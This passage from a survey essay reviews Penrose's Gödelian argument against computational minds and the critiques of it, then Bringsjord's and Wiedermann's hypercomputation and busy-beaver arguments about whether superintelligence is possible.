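The statement that k runs forever on its own text serves as the Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

In 1995 the online journal *Psyche* published nine reviews of the book, and Penrose replied the next year. His critics mostly accepted the argument up to this point. Chalmers thought the conclusion seemed correct, and McDermott called the reasoning convincing but harmless to AI. The argument so far allows that mathematicians' methods are unsound, or that they are sound but nobody can know it. Penrose spent most of a long chapter trying to rule out both possibilities.

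Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, went through Penrose's logic in the most detail in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) and found a string of errors. For example, Penrose wrote that a consistent system F stays consistent if one adds the axiom "F is consistent". This fails when F is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". F is consistent by Gödel's theorem, but adding "F is consistent" makes it inconsistent. Since F includes arithmetic, the new axiom implies that arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Penrose had also used "sound" in two senses, sometimes covering only statements that a program runs for ever and sometimes covering all of arithmetic.

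Feferman did not think these errors alone undermined the argument, and Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman was not defending AI either, since he found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer. He disputed Penrose's view that mathematicians come to trust a formal system by grasping the objects it describes, including infinite sets. Logicians can often justify a system without grasping those objects, by showing that it is consistent if some simpler and more trusted system is. He also quoted the logician George Boolos, who thought it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine.

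### Errors and self-knowledge

McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, denies that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw until 1890. McDermott argues that the mathematical community was in a state of contradiction for those eleven years, and he sees no reason to think that other periods are any better. The example is slightly weaker than he suggests, because the theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. Mathematicians had wrongly accepted a step in Kempe's proof, not a false theorem.

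Penrose (1996) answers that he means what mathematicians can establish in principle, after correcting their mistakes. If this ideal were unsound, he says, all the science that depends on mathematics would collapse. McDermott had already complained that Penrose never explains what makes a conclusion "unassailable". If the unassailable conclusions are the theorems of a formal system, Gödel's theorem applies to that system, and if they rest on a feeling of certainty, nothing guarantees that they are true.

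Penrose also argued that a program could filter out the errors. McDermott reconstructs this argument with a thought experiment in which the world's mathematicians get 500 years to decide whether a program stops on some input, where the program and input together have at most 100 characters, and another 500 years to look for mistakes. Suppose that no wrong answer survives, and that the same holds for longer questions if the mathematicians get more time. If a program can simulate these mathematicians, a second program can collect all their answers to questions up to some length c and draw the consequences. The second program's length barely grows with c, because c appears in it only as a number. For a large enough c, the questions therefore include whether the second program stops on its own text. By the reasoning in Penrose's first argument, the second program misses the answer, and so do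 the simulated mathematicians.

McDermott accepts this proof and calls it ingenious, but he doubts that real mathematicians could do any better. They would need the text of a program that simulates the whole mathematical community and much of its surroundings to identify the missing answer, and they would have to prove that the program is reliable to know that the answer is right. Penrose replied that McDermott had avoided the main difficulty, which is that errors would have to "conspire" to defeat every computable method of removing them. Such a pattern of errors may be surprising, but Penrose's reply does not show that any human can see the truth that the program misses, as the argument requires.

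Chalmers prefers an objection that does not rely on human error. He says that if human error were the argument's only flaw, then people could see the truth of Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound, which he finds implausible. He grants that human mathematical ability is fundamentally sound but denies that anyone could know that the corresponding system F is sound. Penrose had argued that people could check F piece by piece, since each axiom would be evidently true and nobody would rely on a dubious rule of inference. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same results, but those rules may be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

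Discovering by studying the brain that F matches human reasoning would not help the argument either. Those observations would come from outside F, and there is no contradiction in learning from outside a system something that the system cannot prove on its own.

Penrose conceded that such an F is logically possible but thought it far-fetched. It would have to settle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, an ability that would not have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. He thought it more likely that evolution had favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. But a general ability to reason could have evolved for other purposes and still be computable, so the evolutionary argument gives his explanation little support.

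He added that if engineers produced F with neural networks or artificial evolution, they would know the procedures they used and could construct the formal system from them. He conflated constructing a system with knowing that it is sound. Developers of today's neural networks know how they trained them but still cannot guarantee that the networks' answers are true.

### The argument from "I am F"

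Penrose regarded a different argument as the book's main new contribution, and he was surprised that only Chalmers discussed it in detail. In the short version Penrose gave in his reply, a mathematician supposes "I am F", meaning "F captures every method of mathematical proof that humans could use". This argument does not require anyone to examine F and find it sound.

1. She supposes that she is F. She does not need to know it or even believe it.
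2. Human methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the same supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But she has just derived that sentence from the supposition "I am F", and F′ is supposed to contain everything she can derive in this way.
5. This is a contradiction, so she is not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

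McDermott rejects step 2 because, if someone gave him the listing of a program that embodied him, he would have no reason to believe that its conclusions were always correct. He thinks Penrose confuses two kinds of formal system. A computer is a formal system in the sense that exact rules take it from one state to the next, but the sentences it prints need not form a consistent theory. For example, a programmer can easily write a program that answers every statement P with "P and not-P", and the computer running it still follows its rules.

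LaForte, Hayes and Ford make a more general criticism of this kind in *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1998). They argue that Penrose's reasoning depends on shifting between precise and imprecise senses of its key terms.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than Lucas's and found no obvious flaw in it. He eventually rejected the assumption that the mathematician knows she is sound, because that assumption leads to a contradiction even if she is not a program. Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers, had suggested the proof, which adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb. Write $B(S)$ for "the reasoner believes S", and assume the following:

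- If the reasoner can assert $S$, it can also assert $B(S)$.
- It knows that it can draw conclusions: $B(S) \wedge B(S \to T) \to B(T)$.
- It knows that it is aware of its beliefs: $B(S) \to B(B(S))$.
- It asserts that it is consistent: $\neg B(0=1)$.

Gödel's method supplies a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to $\neg B(G)$, that is, "the reasoner does not believe $G$". The reasoner can work out that if it believed $G$, it would believe both that it believes $G$ and, because of what $G$ states, that it does not believe $G$. Its beliefs would then be contradictory, and it has asserted that they are not, so it concludes that it does not believe $G$. This is what $G$ states, so the reasoner asserts $G$ and, by the first assumption, believes it after all.

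This proof does not assume that the reasoner is a program, so when Penrose's mathematician reaches a contradiction, she has no special reason to reject the supposition "I am F". Chalmers instead rejects the assumption that she knows she is sound. He argues that people may be sound, but cannot know it with the certainty that Penrose needs.

Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself if it makes only a limited range of assertions. He imagined one that asserts every true statement of the form "this program never stops on this input" and nothing else. No program could do this, but the reasoner is at least consistent, and it can privately reflect that everything it asserts is true. The sentence G in Chalmers's proof does not have that form, so the reasoner never has to assert it.

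The example shows that trusting oneself need not be contradictory. However, steps of Penrose's argument, such as "I am F" and "F′ is sound", do not have the required form either. They belong to what he called the reasoner's "internal musings", for which he gave no exact rules. He wrote that he would like to hear from a professional logician about it.

Several logicians later took up the problem. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro found that Penrose's argument seems to need a concept of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth, and an equally unrestricted concept of what people can know. If so, its premises are inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these concepts either make the reasoning invalid or require further assumptions. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) agreed that the argument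 needs these concepts, and he built a formal system that includes them and proves Gödel's either-or statement. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern showed that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He found a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but he considers the resulting argument implausible. These findings fit Gödel's expectation that the question would depend on the paradoxes.

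The argument still has defenders. Penrose defended it again in a 2006 address for Gödel's centenary, published in 2011. Savelyev (2020) reworked it in a manuscript, *Universal Gödel statements and computability of intelligence*, and concluded that human intelligence can be fully computable only if human reasoning is fundamentally unsound. He later withdrew a newer version. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, Rapaport (2022) observes that no proof that thinking is uncomputable is as generally accepted as the halting-problem proof.

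### What would follow for machines

Penrose concludes that no program produces exactly the statements humans could in principle prove. Even if he is right, machines might do creative mathematics, and superintelligence might be possible.

Real mathematicians produce only a finite number of theorems. The philosopher Tim Maudlin inferred from this, in his *Psyche* review, that some program could reproduce everything a given person ever says or does. Penrose answered that a program with a stored reply to every possible question would need exponentially more memory than the person has, and that whoever compiled the replies would already have to understand the mathematics. This is a good objection to a stored list, but it does not apply to a program that finds proofs for itself. Such a program might equal every mathematician who will ever live and still fall short of Penrose's ideal.

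Feferman had a separate reason for doubting that machines could do mathematics as people do. Mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, and he thought that machines could not share the understanding involved. Recent AI proofs are strong evidence against this if it means that machines cannot find important new proofs. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann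 Hypothesis*.

A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not affect the argument from Gödel's theorem. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain program never stops, which is the kind of statement Penrose wrote about. But a computer-checked proof is a proof in a formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not limit how many of those a program can find.

Penrose's expectations about computers have held up less well than his logic. His book includes a dialogue with a robot mathematician, and he wrote in his reply that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse so fluently and intelligently. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer's lack of understanding. Chatbots now hold conversations of this kind. Penrose could still maintain that they don't understand what they say, but that would mean fluent conversation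 requires less understanding than he thought.

McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took Penrose to mean that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. Penrose proposed that a non-computable process takes place in microtubules, protein structures inside neurons. The proteins would be in several arrangements at once, in a quantum superposition, and no program could calculate which arrangement would result. Chalmers pointed out in his reply to Bringsjord that if brains work like this, engineers could try to use the same process.

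The limitation on digital computers might also be very small. Penrose's argument identifies only one truth that a given system F cannot prove, F's own Gödel sentence, and a second program can prove that sentence by taking it as an axiom. A machine with this gap would not meet Good's definition, but it could still be better than people at designing machines, the ability on which an intelligence explosion depends.

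## Would surpassing humans require computing the uncomputable?

Penrose argued that human understanding goes beyond computation, but he left open how far. Other researchers tried to determine this by asking which problems a mind could solve given unlimited time. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued that people can solve problems that no program can, and that ordinary programs can never create anything with the same ability. Jiří Wiedermann, a Czech computer scientist, accepted that machines may match people but argued that they will never solve a kind of problem that people cannot. Both drew on the theory of hypercomputation, the computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute.

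### Machines more powerful than a Turing machine

Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, uses "Turing Limit" for the boundary between functions that programs can compute and functions that they cannot. The halting function, which gives 1 for every program that stops and 0 for every program that runs forever, lies beyond this limit. The limit does not depend on speed, so NP-complete problems lie below it however long they take to solve, as does everything that a standard quantum computer can do.

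*Computing Nature* (2012) credits the word "hypercomputation" to the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, and "super-Turing computation" to the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann. In 1995 Siegelmann described one of the best-known models of such computation, a neural network whose connection strengths are real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a single connection strength can hold an answer for every program. If all programs are numbered, one such strength is the decimal $w$ between 0 and 1 whose $n$th digit is 1 if program $n$ eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. A network with a connection of strength $w$ can multiply by ten, read off the first digit, drop it and repeat. After $n$ rounds it has determined whether program $n$ stops, which solves the halting problem. If every connection strength is a fraction, the digits follow a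 repeating pattern, and the network can do no more than a Turing machine.

Siegelmann's research group describes a later version on its page *Super-Turing Computation*. In this version, all the connection strengths are fractions, but the network can toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, where $p$ is a real number. The network can't read $p$ directly and has to estimate it by counting heads. Each further decimal digit takes about a hundred times as many tosses, but the estimates are still enough for the network to exceed the Turing Limit. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) presents her networks as a natural model of how the brain computes.

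*Infinite Time Turing Machines*, by Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis (2000), describes a second model, which contains no uncomputable number and lets an ordinary Turing machine continue after infinitely many steps. After all of steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, the head returns to the start of the tape and the machine enters a special "limit" state. Each square then holds the symbol it settled on, or a 1 if it kept changing. To find out whether a program stops, the machine runs it and writes a 1 in the first square if the program stops. At the limit, the machine reads that square. These machines can settle every statement of arithmetic, but none of them can solve the halting problem for machines of their own kind.

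Hamkins's plainer introduction, also called *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, describes Copeland's interest in machines that would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time by taking half a second for the first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and so on. If Yudkowsky's speed argument were literally true, and each doubling of speed took half as long as the one before, computers would become machines of this kind, completing infinitely many steps within four years.

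### What goes in and what comes out

The best-known critic of hypercomputation was the American logician Martin Davis (not Ernest Davis, who wrote about the state of AI). *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024) summarises his argument against Siegelmann's networks. In 1939 Turing had described a machine that can consult an "oracle", a black box that supplies answers the machine could not work out. With a suitable oracle, the machine can solve any yes-or-no problem about whole numbers, because the oracle can be a list of the answers. Siegelmann's $w$ is such a list, written as a decimal. To set the connection to the right strength, an engineer would already need to know which programs stop. Davis concluded that these devices give uncomputable outputs only because someone has supplied an uncomputable input.

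Davis argued that we could not read the number from nature, for example from the length of a metal rod, because no scientific observation gives access to a real number with full precision. Atoms are about $10^{-10}$ metres across, so measuring a one-metre rod yields about ten digits. Ten digits answer the halting problem for ten programs, which a short table could also do. The survey *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) notes that extra precision in an analogue device requires exponentially growing resources. It also compares real-number hypercomputers to equations for animal populations, which treat the number of animals as a real number to make the mathematics easier. Nobody infers from these equations that a population can contain infinitely many digits of information.

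The infinite-time machine starts with an ordinary program and a blank tape, so Davis's point about inputs does not apply to it. The difficulty is its infinite number of steps. *Practical intractability* (2012) sorts the objections of Davis and others into an "Argument by Infinity" and an "Argument by Physical Vagueness", which together cover most proposals. Neither argument proves that hypercomputation is impossible. Davis knew this, and *Martin Davis* (2025), a survey of his work, quotes him asking whether anyone can "really utterly exclude" a physical process with an uncomputable result.

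If someone did find a machine that computes something uncomputable, it would be hard to recognise. Later papers credit Davis, who wrote *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, with observing that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. If a black box correctly answered the halting problem for a million programs, a program containing a list of those answers would do the same. To conclude that the box will be right about every program, we would need a theory of how it works.

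The same difficulty applies to any claim that people hypercompute, since all the people who have ever lived have given only finitely many answers. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Davis thought there was every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms. He said it was unknown whether they do anything else, but thought the simplest hypothesis was that they don't. Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu published a reply in 2012, listed in RAIR Lab's *Publication List* as "The Myth of 'The Myth of Hypercomputation'".

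### Bringsjord's case that people hypercompute

Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen gave the fullest version of the claim in *Superminds* (2003). They held that human beings are at once ordinary computers, hypercomputers and conscious subjects, and that human consciousness does not reduce to any information processing. They presented a version of the argument from Gödel's theorem, attacked the Church–Turing thesis, and argued that thinking, unlike computation, is irreversible. They also argued that people reason about infinitely long objects in ways that no program can.

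Mathematicians study infinitely long sentences. For example, "there are only finitely many stars" can be written as "there are no stars, or exactly one, or exactly two", and so on without end. But a proof about such a sentence is a finite text, which can usually be written in set theory and then checked by a program. Bringsjord anticipated this reply in 2009. He wrote that many AI researchers would expect to re-express the mathematics of hypercomputation in a form that ordinary programs can handle, but he offered no proof that they couldn't.

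Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004) made a second argument in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, published in a leading theory journal, *Theoretical Computer Science*. They argue from the possibility that minds hypercompute to the conclusion that they do. No Turing machine could possibly solve the halting problem, so if a person possibly could, that person has a property every Turing machine lacks and is not a Turing machine. The reasoning is valid, but someone who thinks people are Turing machines will deny that a person could possibly solve the halting problem. We can imagine a person solving it without an obvious contradiction, but this is weak evidence that it is possible, because people could also imagine a method for solving it before Turing proved that there isn't one.

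In 2009 Bringsjord also gave what he called empirical evidence. Descartes had predicted in the seventeenth century that no machine would use language as people do, or act sensibly in all the situations that reason can deal with, and Bringsjord wrote that the prediction still held. This was a reasonable description of the AI of 2009, but it does not support hypercomputation, because a machine may fail a test only because nobody has written a good enough program. Fluent chatbots have also since refuted the part about language. His other evidence was that people invented the mathematics of hypercomputation, which requires reasoning about functions above the Turing Limit. But reasoning about a function is much easier than computing it. For example, a program can check every line of the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

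### The busy-beaver argument

The most precise of Bringsjord's arguments uses a problem that the mathematician Tibor Radó published in 1962. The problem concerns all Turing machines that have $n$ working states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run for ever. Radó used $\Sigma(n)$ for the largest number of 1s that any of the others leaves on the tape when it stops, and he called a machine that leaves that many a busy beaver. A related number, $S(n)$, is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before stopping.

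| States | Possible machines | $\Sigma(n)$: most 1s | $S(n)$: most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20,736 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | about 17 million | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | about 26 billion | 13 | 107 |
| 5 | about 63 trillion | 4,098 | 47,176,870 |

No program can compute $\Sigma(n)$ for every $n$. Suppose one did. For any $n$, we could build a machine that writes $n$ on its tape, runs this program to produce $\Sigma(n)$ 1s and adds one more. Writing $n$ takes roughly as many states as $n$ has binary digits, and the rest takes a fixed number of states, so for large $n$ the whole machine has fewer than $n$ states. By the definition of $\Sigma$ it can leave at most $\Sigma(n)$ 1s, yet it leaves $\Sigma(n)+1$. The same reasoning shows that $\Sigma$ eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute.

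Bringsjord and seven colleagues built their argument on this function in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006). Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, a set of conference slides, states its two main claims. Computationalism, the view that Bringsjord opposes, is the claim that every person is a Turing machine whose complexity is at most some number $k$. The premise against it is that if the human mind can compute $\Sigma(n)$, it can eventually compute $\Sigma(n+1)$. The argument then runs:

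1. People have computed $\Sigma(1)$.
2. By the premise, they can eventually compute $\Sigma(2)$, then $\Sigma(3)$, and so on. So the human mind can compute $\Sigma(n)$ for every $n$.
3. No Turing machine can do this.
4. People are therefore not Turing machines of limited complexity.

The limit $k$ matters because, for any single $n$, some machine prints $\Sigma(n)$, even if it simply has the answer built in. Without the limit, a defender of computationalism could say that a mathematician becomes a different, larger machine each time she finds a new value.

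The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the premise. In 2006 the evidence for that premise consisted of four values. *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, reports a result that counts heavily against it. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the busy-beaver numbers from the 7,910th onward, and Stefan O'Rear later lowered this to the 748th. The method is to build a machine with that many states that searches for a contradiction in the axioms and stops only if it finds one. Anyone who knew the value of $S$ for machines of this size could run the machine for that many steps and, if it had not stopped, conclude that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove the value of $S$ either.

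To keep going past this point, mathematicians would repeatedly need new axioms, and would have to know that each one was true. Someone who believes that human insight can always supply such axioms already believes what Lucas and Penrose were trying to prove. That premise may be true, but it is hardly more certain than the conclusion. Bringsjord and his co-authors call their argument "formidable, not conclusive" in the abstract of *A new Gödelian argument*.

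Joachim Hertel tried to add evidence for the premise by working on $\Sigma(5)$. Known methods had settled all but 1,676,482 of the five-state machines. Hertel encoded the tape on each side of the head as a whole number. A computer program then found patterns in how the two numbers changed and used those patterns to prove by induction that 1,468,620 of the remaining machines never stop. Hertel described this as a small step towards validating Bringsjord's argument. But since a program found the patterns and produced the proofs, they are not evidence of a human ability that programs lack.

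The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that began in 2022, confirmed the five-state values in 2024 with a proof that the program Coq checked. Myers reports that it had about twenty contributors, most of them without academic credentials. People and computers extended the list together, but it took more than sixty years after Radó's article to reach the fifth value, and the proof is well within what a formal system can prove.

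### Why Bringsjord thought the chain of machines would fail

Bringsjord brought these ideas to bear on superintelligence in "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle", his contribution to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article. Chalmers summarises it using two levels. M2 contains systems that can do what Turing machines can do, and M3 contains systems that can do more. The main argument is:

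1. People will make AI by ordinary programming, so it will be at level M2.
2. A system at level M2 can never create one at level M3. Its successors will therefore be at M2 as well, and so will theirs.
3. AI++, machine intelligence far beyond the human level, would have to be at M3.
4. So no chain of machines that starts with ordinary AI leads to AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

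Bringsjord's secondary argument places people at M3. If AI is confined to M2, it never reaches even the human level, and the equivalence premise is false. Unlike the main argument, this one depends on the claim that people hypercompute.

Bringsjord's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* argues instead that belief in the singularity rests on faith. In the extended abstract, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord distinguish three grounds for believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen: a deductive argument, direct observation, and faith. They find no good argument for the singularity and no observations that favour it, which leaves faith. Believers could be relying on faith even if an intelligence explosion happened next year. The finished chapter presents hypercomputing minds only as a possibility that Chalmers's premises have not excluded. That is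 enough to show that the premises are not certain, but few advocates claimed certainty. Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that questions about future technology require considering several scenarios and watching for signs of each.

Chalmers made four replies to the symposium paper. The first two concern the main argument.

He begins with step 3. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, yet for all anyone has shown, they are at the same level, M2. If so, one system can be far more intelligent than another at the same level, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that humans are near the top of M2. This reply is especially strong against an argument about AI++, which Chalmers defined as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If a mouse and a human can share a level, so can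 a human and AI++. Some definitions of ideal intelligence, such as Hutter's AIXI, describe an agent that no program can implement, but neither Good nor Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be ideal.

Chalmers could have gone further, because no brain or computer has the endless tape of a Turing machine. Any object of limited size and energy can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. A mouse, Einstein and the largest data centre are therefore in the same computational class, which is less powerful than that of Turing machines. Differences in what they achieve must come from something else, such as speed, memory or the quality of their methods.

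His second reply is about step 2. The theorem that a program cannot produce uncomputable results applies to a program that has only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains a process that no program can simulate, an ordinary program with instruments and robot arms might direct the construction of a device that uses it. Chalmers is right that nothing in computability theory rules this out, but Davis's objection limits how much it helps. An AI trying to build Siegelmann's network could not calculate $w$ and would have to find it somewhere. Even a process that yields uncomputable digits might be useless. Tossing a fair coin forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print, but the sequence could not be used to answer any question that a program cannot answer.

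Chalmers's other two replies concern the secondary argument. He rejects the arguments from Gödel's theorem that would place people at M3, and adds that even if people are there, engineers might copy whatever put them there. To establish that AI will always stay below the human level, Bringsjord therefore has to show both that brains hypercompute and that nothing people build ever could.

### Wiedermann's argument

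In the same year, Wiedermann published *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence*. He begins by pointing out that the usual Turing machine is a poor model of a mind, which Bringsjord's two levels do not reflect. The machine receives its whole input at the start, prints an answer and stops, whereas a person or an animal constantly receives new input, changes in response to it, and belongs to a species that evolves.

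Wiedermann models a mind of fixed size as a finite machine that turns an endless stream of inputs into an endless stream of outputs. He supports this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre can store at most about $10^{31}$ bits, and so has a finite number of possible configurations, around $2^{10^{31}}$.

Wiedermann represents evolution as an infinite sequence of these finite machines, which he calls an evolving automaton. Each machine replaces the one before and keeps some of its states, just as knowledge passes from one generation to the next, or from old hardware to its replacement. There may be no program that generates the sequence, because evolutionary pressure and chance may determine what the next machine is like.

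Wiedermann and the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen had already proved that evolving automata can do exactly what interactive Turing machines with advice can do. Such a machine receives a stream of inputs and can request "advice", a finite text from outside that may be uncomputable. The advice may depend only on the number of symbols the machine has read so far.

A machine with the right advice can solve the halting problem. For each length $n$, let the advice be the program and input of that length that run longest before stopping. The machine runs this program until it stops and counts the steps, then runs the program being tested, with its input, for the same number of steps. If the tested program has not stopped by then, it never will, because no program and input of that length run longer and still stop. Wiedermann concludes that minds, as he models them, can in principle exceed the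 Turing Limit. He also proves that machines can solve more problems with longer advice, without any upper limit, so there are infinitely many levels above the human one.

Wiedermann thinks that nobody can use this result, though it seems to favor superintelligence, because the proof shows that suitable advice exists but gives no way of finding it. Davis would have made the same complaint. Another reason for caution is that the model exceeds the Turing Limit only because its sequence of machines is infinite. Any actual species or series of computers has had a finite history, which a program could reproduce step by step.

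### The arithmetical hierarchy

Wiedermann then estimates where human intelligence lies on a scale of unsolvable problems that logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy. In what follows, $P$ is a property that a program can always check. The lowest levels are:

- $\Sigma_1$, statements of the form "there is an $x$ such that $P(x)$". An example is "this program stops", where $x$ is the number of steps it takes. If the statement is true, we find out by waiting.
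- $\Pi_1$, statements of the form "for every $x$, $P(x)$", such as "this program never stops". If the statement is false, we find out by waiting.
- $\Sigma_2$, statements of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, $P(x,y)$". An example is "this program stops on only finitely many inputs". It means that there is some number $x$ such that, on inputs larger than $x$, the program never stops however long it runs.

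For a $\Sigma_2$ statement, waiting is no longer guaranteed to settle the matter either way. If we have seen the program stop on a thousand inputs, the next one may be the last or there may be infinitely many to come. Each added alternation of "there is" and "for every" gives a harder class of problems. (The $\Sigma$ in these names has nothing to do with Radó's function.)

Wiedermann's thesis is that human-level intelligence reaches no higher than $\Sigma_2$. He does not claim that people can solve every problem in that class. He calls it a thesis because human intelligence is too loosely defined for a mathematical theorem. He supports it by noting that Penrose and several logicians had arrived at similar levels, and by using the red-green Turing machine, another model that he devised with van Leeuwen.

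A red-green machine is an ordinary Turing machine that never stops and has a colour for each of its states. It accepts an input if it eventually stays green for ever. For example, such a machine can recognise programs that stop on only finitely many inputs. It tries the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer times, and is green except when it briefly turns red after finding a new input on which the program stops. It eventually stays green if there are finitely many such inputs, and keeps turning red if there are infinitely many. Wiedermann compares this to a person who changes her mind several times about a difficult question before settling on an answer. He and van Leeuwen proved that these machines accept exactly the $\Sigma_2$ problems.

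A laptop with enough memory could run a red-green machine, which needs no oracle or unknown physics. But nobody watching the light can tell whether it has changed for the last time. In this sense, $\Sigma_2$ describes what both people and computers can do if they may revise their answers and never have to say when they have finished, so placing human minds there does not place them above computers.

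Faster hardware might seem to offer a way upwards, and Wiedermann uses busy beavers to argue that it doesn't. The obvious way to find out whether a program stops is to run it and see, but one has to know how long to wait. For programs as small as a five-state Turing machine, 47,176,870 steps are enough. Wiedermann cites a six-state machine that stops only after more than $10^{2879}$ steps, a record that later searches have far exceeded. Suppose a computer performs $10^{18}$ steps a second and doubles its speed every year. It would need about 9,500 years to run this machine to the end. With ten states, the number of 1s that a busy beaver leaves is larger than

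$$3^{3^{3^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}}$$

with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in the tower. Doubling the speed every year barely makes a difference, because the number of years needed is itself a tower only about one storey lower. Since the busy-beaver numbers overtake every computable function, no steady trend of the sort that Kurzweil plotted will ever catch up with them.

Wiedermann concludes that AI may well reach the human level but will not progress substantially to higher levels of the hierarchy. The only theoretical exception he mentions uses a black hole. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer outside the black hole could run forever while someone falling in receives its signals within a finite time by their own clock. He expects no progress on this idea without progress in physics.

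### Does Chalmers's reply also work against Wiedermann?

Chalmers did not reply to Wiedermann, but his point about mice and Einstein applies. Wiedermann measures intelligence by the class of problems a system could solve with unlimited time, whereas Good, Chalmers and Bostrom compare what people and machines actually achieve in the time they have. Wiedermann cites Chalmers's article, but equates superintelligence with solving problems that human minds cannot solve even in principle. He grants that future systems will solve the problems within human reach much faster and more reliably than people do. Someone who uses Bostrom's definition could accept Wiedermann's whole argument and still expect superintelligence.

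The mathematics holds up, and Wiedermann's argument, unlike Bringsjord's, doesn't assume that people have an ability machines lack. Chalmers's third and fourth replies therefore don't affect it, since they defend machines against the claim that they fall short of people. His second reply, that an AI could exploit uncomputable processes in nature, amounts to the exception Wiedermann makes for black holes.

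His result does count against a stronger idea of superintelligence, on which a machine's thoughts would be as far beyond people as algebra is beyond a dog. A dog cannot follow the rules of algebra, but a person with pencil and paper can follow the rules of any program, so nothing a digital superintelligence works out is beyond people in principle. In practice, a person doing one step a second would take about three million years to work through one second of a machine with Moravec's $10^{14}$ instructions per second, and doing so would not make them more likely to understand the result.

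### Later uses of the argument

Bringsjord himself did much of the later work on these arguments. RAIR Lab lists a 2013 paper by Govindarajulu, John Licato and Bringsjord on small steps towards hypercomputation, in which machines would check and generate infinitely long proofs. Bringsjord still recommends the 2004 modal argument on his homepage, as preparation for a forthcoming book on whether AI will match human intelligence. A clear example of work from outside the group is Hertel's slides, which build on the busy-beaver paper.

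The question has come up again in connection with quantum computers. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), writing in a philosophy of science journal, ask whether quantum computing could lead to superintelligence, and also discuss hypercomputation. They conclude that quantum technology alone will not be enough and shows no clear path to superintelligence. Wiedermann reached a similar conclusion, though they may have arrived at theirs independently.

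In a 2022 Mind Matters podcast, *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*, Bringsjord gave a reason for scepticism that does not depend on hypercomputation. He said that predictions based on processor speed reflect "some kind of hardware fetish", because the hard part is discovering which processes to run. Chalmers had also thought that software was the bottleneck. Under this objection, suitable programs may exist, but the arrival of superintelligence depends on how much work it takes to find them.

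## Does computational complexity rule out an intelligence explosion?

Complexity theory measures how much computation a problem takes, so it might show that finding ever better AI programs takes too much. Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who had reviewed Penrose's book, tried to prove something like this in 2012. He criticized Chalmers's idea of extendible methods, which are ways of building AI that can easily be improved, because the extension premise depends on them.

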